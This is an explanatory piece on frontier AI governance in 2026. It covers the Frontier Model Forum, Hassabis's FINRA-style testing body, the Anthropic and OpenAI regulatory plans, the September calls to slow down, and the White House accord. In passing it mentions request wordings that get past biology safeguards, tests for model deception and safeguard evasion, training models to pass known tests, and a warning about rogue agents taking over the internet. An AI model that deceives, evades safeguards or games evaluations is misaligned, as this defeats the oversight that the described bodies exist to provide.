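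In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats from misuse and worrying new capabilities. If OpenAI finds a way to word requests that gets past its biology safeguards, for instance, it can warn Google before somebody tries the same wording on Gemini. This helps even if the companies trust one another very little, because each wants to know about attacks.

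The Frontier Model Forum can't inspect a member, order it to fix a model or delay a release. The public also sees little of what the companies tell one another. The Forum could not easily organise a slowdown either, because competitors that agree to hold back products may break competition law. China's leading developers were not among its first six members, so any agreement between those six would have left out the strongest open-weight models.

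### Hassabis's standards body, step by step

Hassabis's most detailed plan is for shared oversight rather than joint development. In July 2026, having failed to win independent control over DeepMind's own AGI, he proposed outside checks on the whole industry. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* takes as its model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers. The brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

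His plan would work like this:

1. The United States establishes the body under federal oversight. Industry provides most of the money, because good experts and large-scale tests are expensive. The board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.
2. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", whether it is American or foreign, open or closed. Models below them are exempt.
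3. Developers voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for deception or attempts to get around safeguards.
4. Once the tests have proved effective, they become compulsory. A frontier model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the American market.
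5. Developers work with the body to fix critical flaws found after release. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown.

Hassabis told Axios that most board members should be independent and that he wanted the body running "before year-end" (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). He had already briefed the Trump administration. A month earlier, the government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. A company can plan for a 30-day review much more easily than for an overnight freeze.

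The fourth step would give outsiders the power to stop a release, which they have never had over DeepMind. The voluntary stage is much weaker. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a company could hand over a model two days before launch and still take part.

The thresholds are also hard to set, because raising them could exempt dangerous models. Hassabis wants the body to update them as AI advances, perhaps every quarter along with its tests. Suppose a model must solve 60% of a set of hacking problems to count as frontier-class this year, and 85% next year. A new open-weight model that solves 70% next year would be exempt from testing, although it is more dangerous than one the body insisted on testing the year before. The body could avoid this by keeping a fixed threshold for danger alongside the moving one for the frontier.

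He expects the body to develop the first tests with the laboratories and later write its own, which it would keep secret. Secrecy matters because a developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them without making it safer.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans

The heads of all three leading laboratories published plans for regulating AI within five weeks. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent tests before release and an American-led body that could restrict access to dangerous models. They disagreed mainly about how much power the government should have.

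Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. He later elaborated, calling for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios column.

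OpenAI supported mandatory national safety requirements and said it would work with other laboratories with or without the government. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, quotes OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, on the need for international agreement about "when and how development should slow or stop".

| | Hassabis | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would check models | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Independent assessors, under national rules | A federal agency, with outside evaluators inside the laboratories |
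| What could be stopped | Deployment in the US, once tests are compulsory | Access to models judged too dangerous | Release and training |
| How development would slow | The body would coordinate it if necessary | International standards would help decide when | A 60- to 90-day wait between generations, among other measures |

Anthropic's wait is the easiest of these measures to verify, because an inspector only needs to check two dates, but it is also the most vulnerable to foreign competition. If American companies lead Chinese ones by six months, two 90-day waits could erase that lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because people and older models would continue the research during the waits.

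### Who would the rules protect?

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for rules but objected to the leading companies writing them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with those companies, but the concern is reasonable. A body that depends on a few firms for money and experts may hesitate to fail their models and come to treat their way of working as the only safe one.

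Hassabis's exemption for smaller models and his independent majority partly address this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also argues that the success of a FINRA-style regulator will depend on its design. A compulsory, fixed fee would be a useful addition, though it would require legislation. If Google instead supplied a quarter of the budget voluntarily and could withdraw it after a bad result, the testers would know they might lose that funding if they reported one. Elon Musk has suggested that competitors review one another's models for a week or two, since they have the knowledge and a reason to find faults. However, competitors would also have a reason to report faults that don't exist.

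American leadership raises another problem, because the results would affect people everywhere. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that control must not rest with "a handful of entities" and should involve many countries and academia. Hassabis replies in effect that someone has to start, and presents the American body as a step towards international standards. He is right that the United States has unusual leverage, since most of the leading laboratories are there. But its government also buys AI for military use, and a president could favour friendly companies. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) therefore prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control.

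A 30-day review would not by itself be a great burden for open models, since Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a pass. If testers examine an altered version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, some open models may fail where a closed model with the same abilities would pass. This would put open developers at a disadvantage, though it would reflect a real difference in risk. Open-source members of the board could make sure that testers measured that difference instead of assuming it.

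A ban on deployment in the United States would also do little to stop a foreign developer from posting a model's weights on a server abroad, though it could keep American cloud companies from running the model.

### The September calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay that called on the industry to pace frontier model development. He warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps in as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Sam Altman and Hassabis had all expressed support by that evening. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment".

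Four days later, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, with Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika as directors and Legg as managing editor. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that Legg told the Financial Times that Amodei's proposal was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". Hassabis had responded more warmly. Legg also said it was too early to declare AGI had arrived.

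The DeepMind Institute republished Hassabis's July plan alongside essays on other questions. In one, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for coping with economic disruption from AI. The institute gives researchers a public place to discuss who should benefit from AGI, which DeepMind's founding mission left vague, but it has no say over Google's products.

Other technology leaders rejected a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought market forces were enough. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise their calls for a slowdown were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

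Sacks had a point, because nothing prevents a company from delaying its own models. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, which is the reason for a common rule. Amodei accepted a similar limit between countries, writing that democracies could slow down only as far as their companies' lead over those in authoritarian states, above all China, allowed.

A promise to slow down is also hard to check. Altman said progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and outsiders can't observe how fast it would otherwise have been. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon within weeks of Hassabis's statement. This doesn't prove that Google ignored the call, since it might otherwise have released both models sooner. To make a meaningful commitment, a company would have to name a date, a test or a limit on computing power in advance.

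### What existed by December 2026

The government had shown some interest in Hassabis's idea. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported within days of his essay that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with input from industry. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then hoped to launch the body themselves, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed in Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undecided.

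Government oversight is an important part of the FINRA model. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A laboratory could leave a purely private body whenever it disliked a result, much as DeepMind disbanded its panel of health reviewers. The companies could reduce this risk by signing contracts with financial penalties for leaving, but they have not announced any.

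On 29 September Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, including independent audits, internal controls and a board-level committee to review reports on those controls. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Congress was at an impasse over legislation. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* had warned that month against letting voluntary commitments become a permanent substitute for law.

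On 1 December Hassabis backed a statement by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the need for human oversight and safety standards that change with the technology, according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相* (2026). The next day, VandeHei and Allen wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. Terry reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's latest proposals met a "chilly reception" outside his own company.

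Four weeks before Hassabis's deadline for a working body, no government had founded a joint AGI project, and the three companies had not announced the launch of their Standards Authority.
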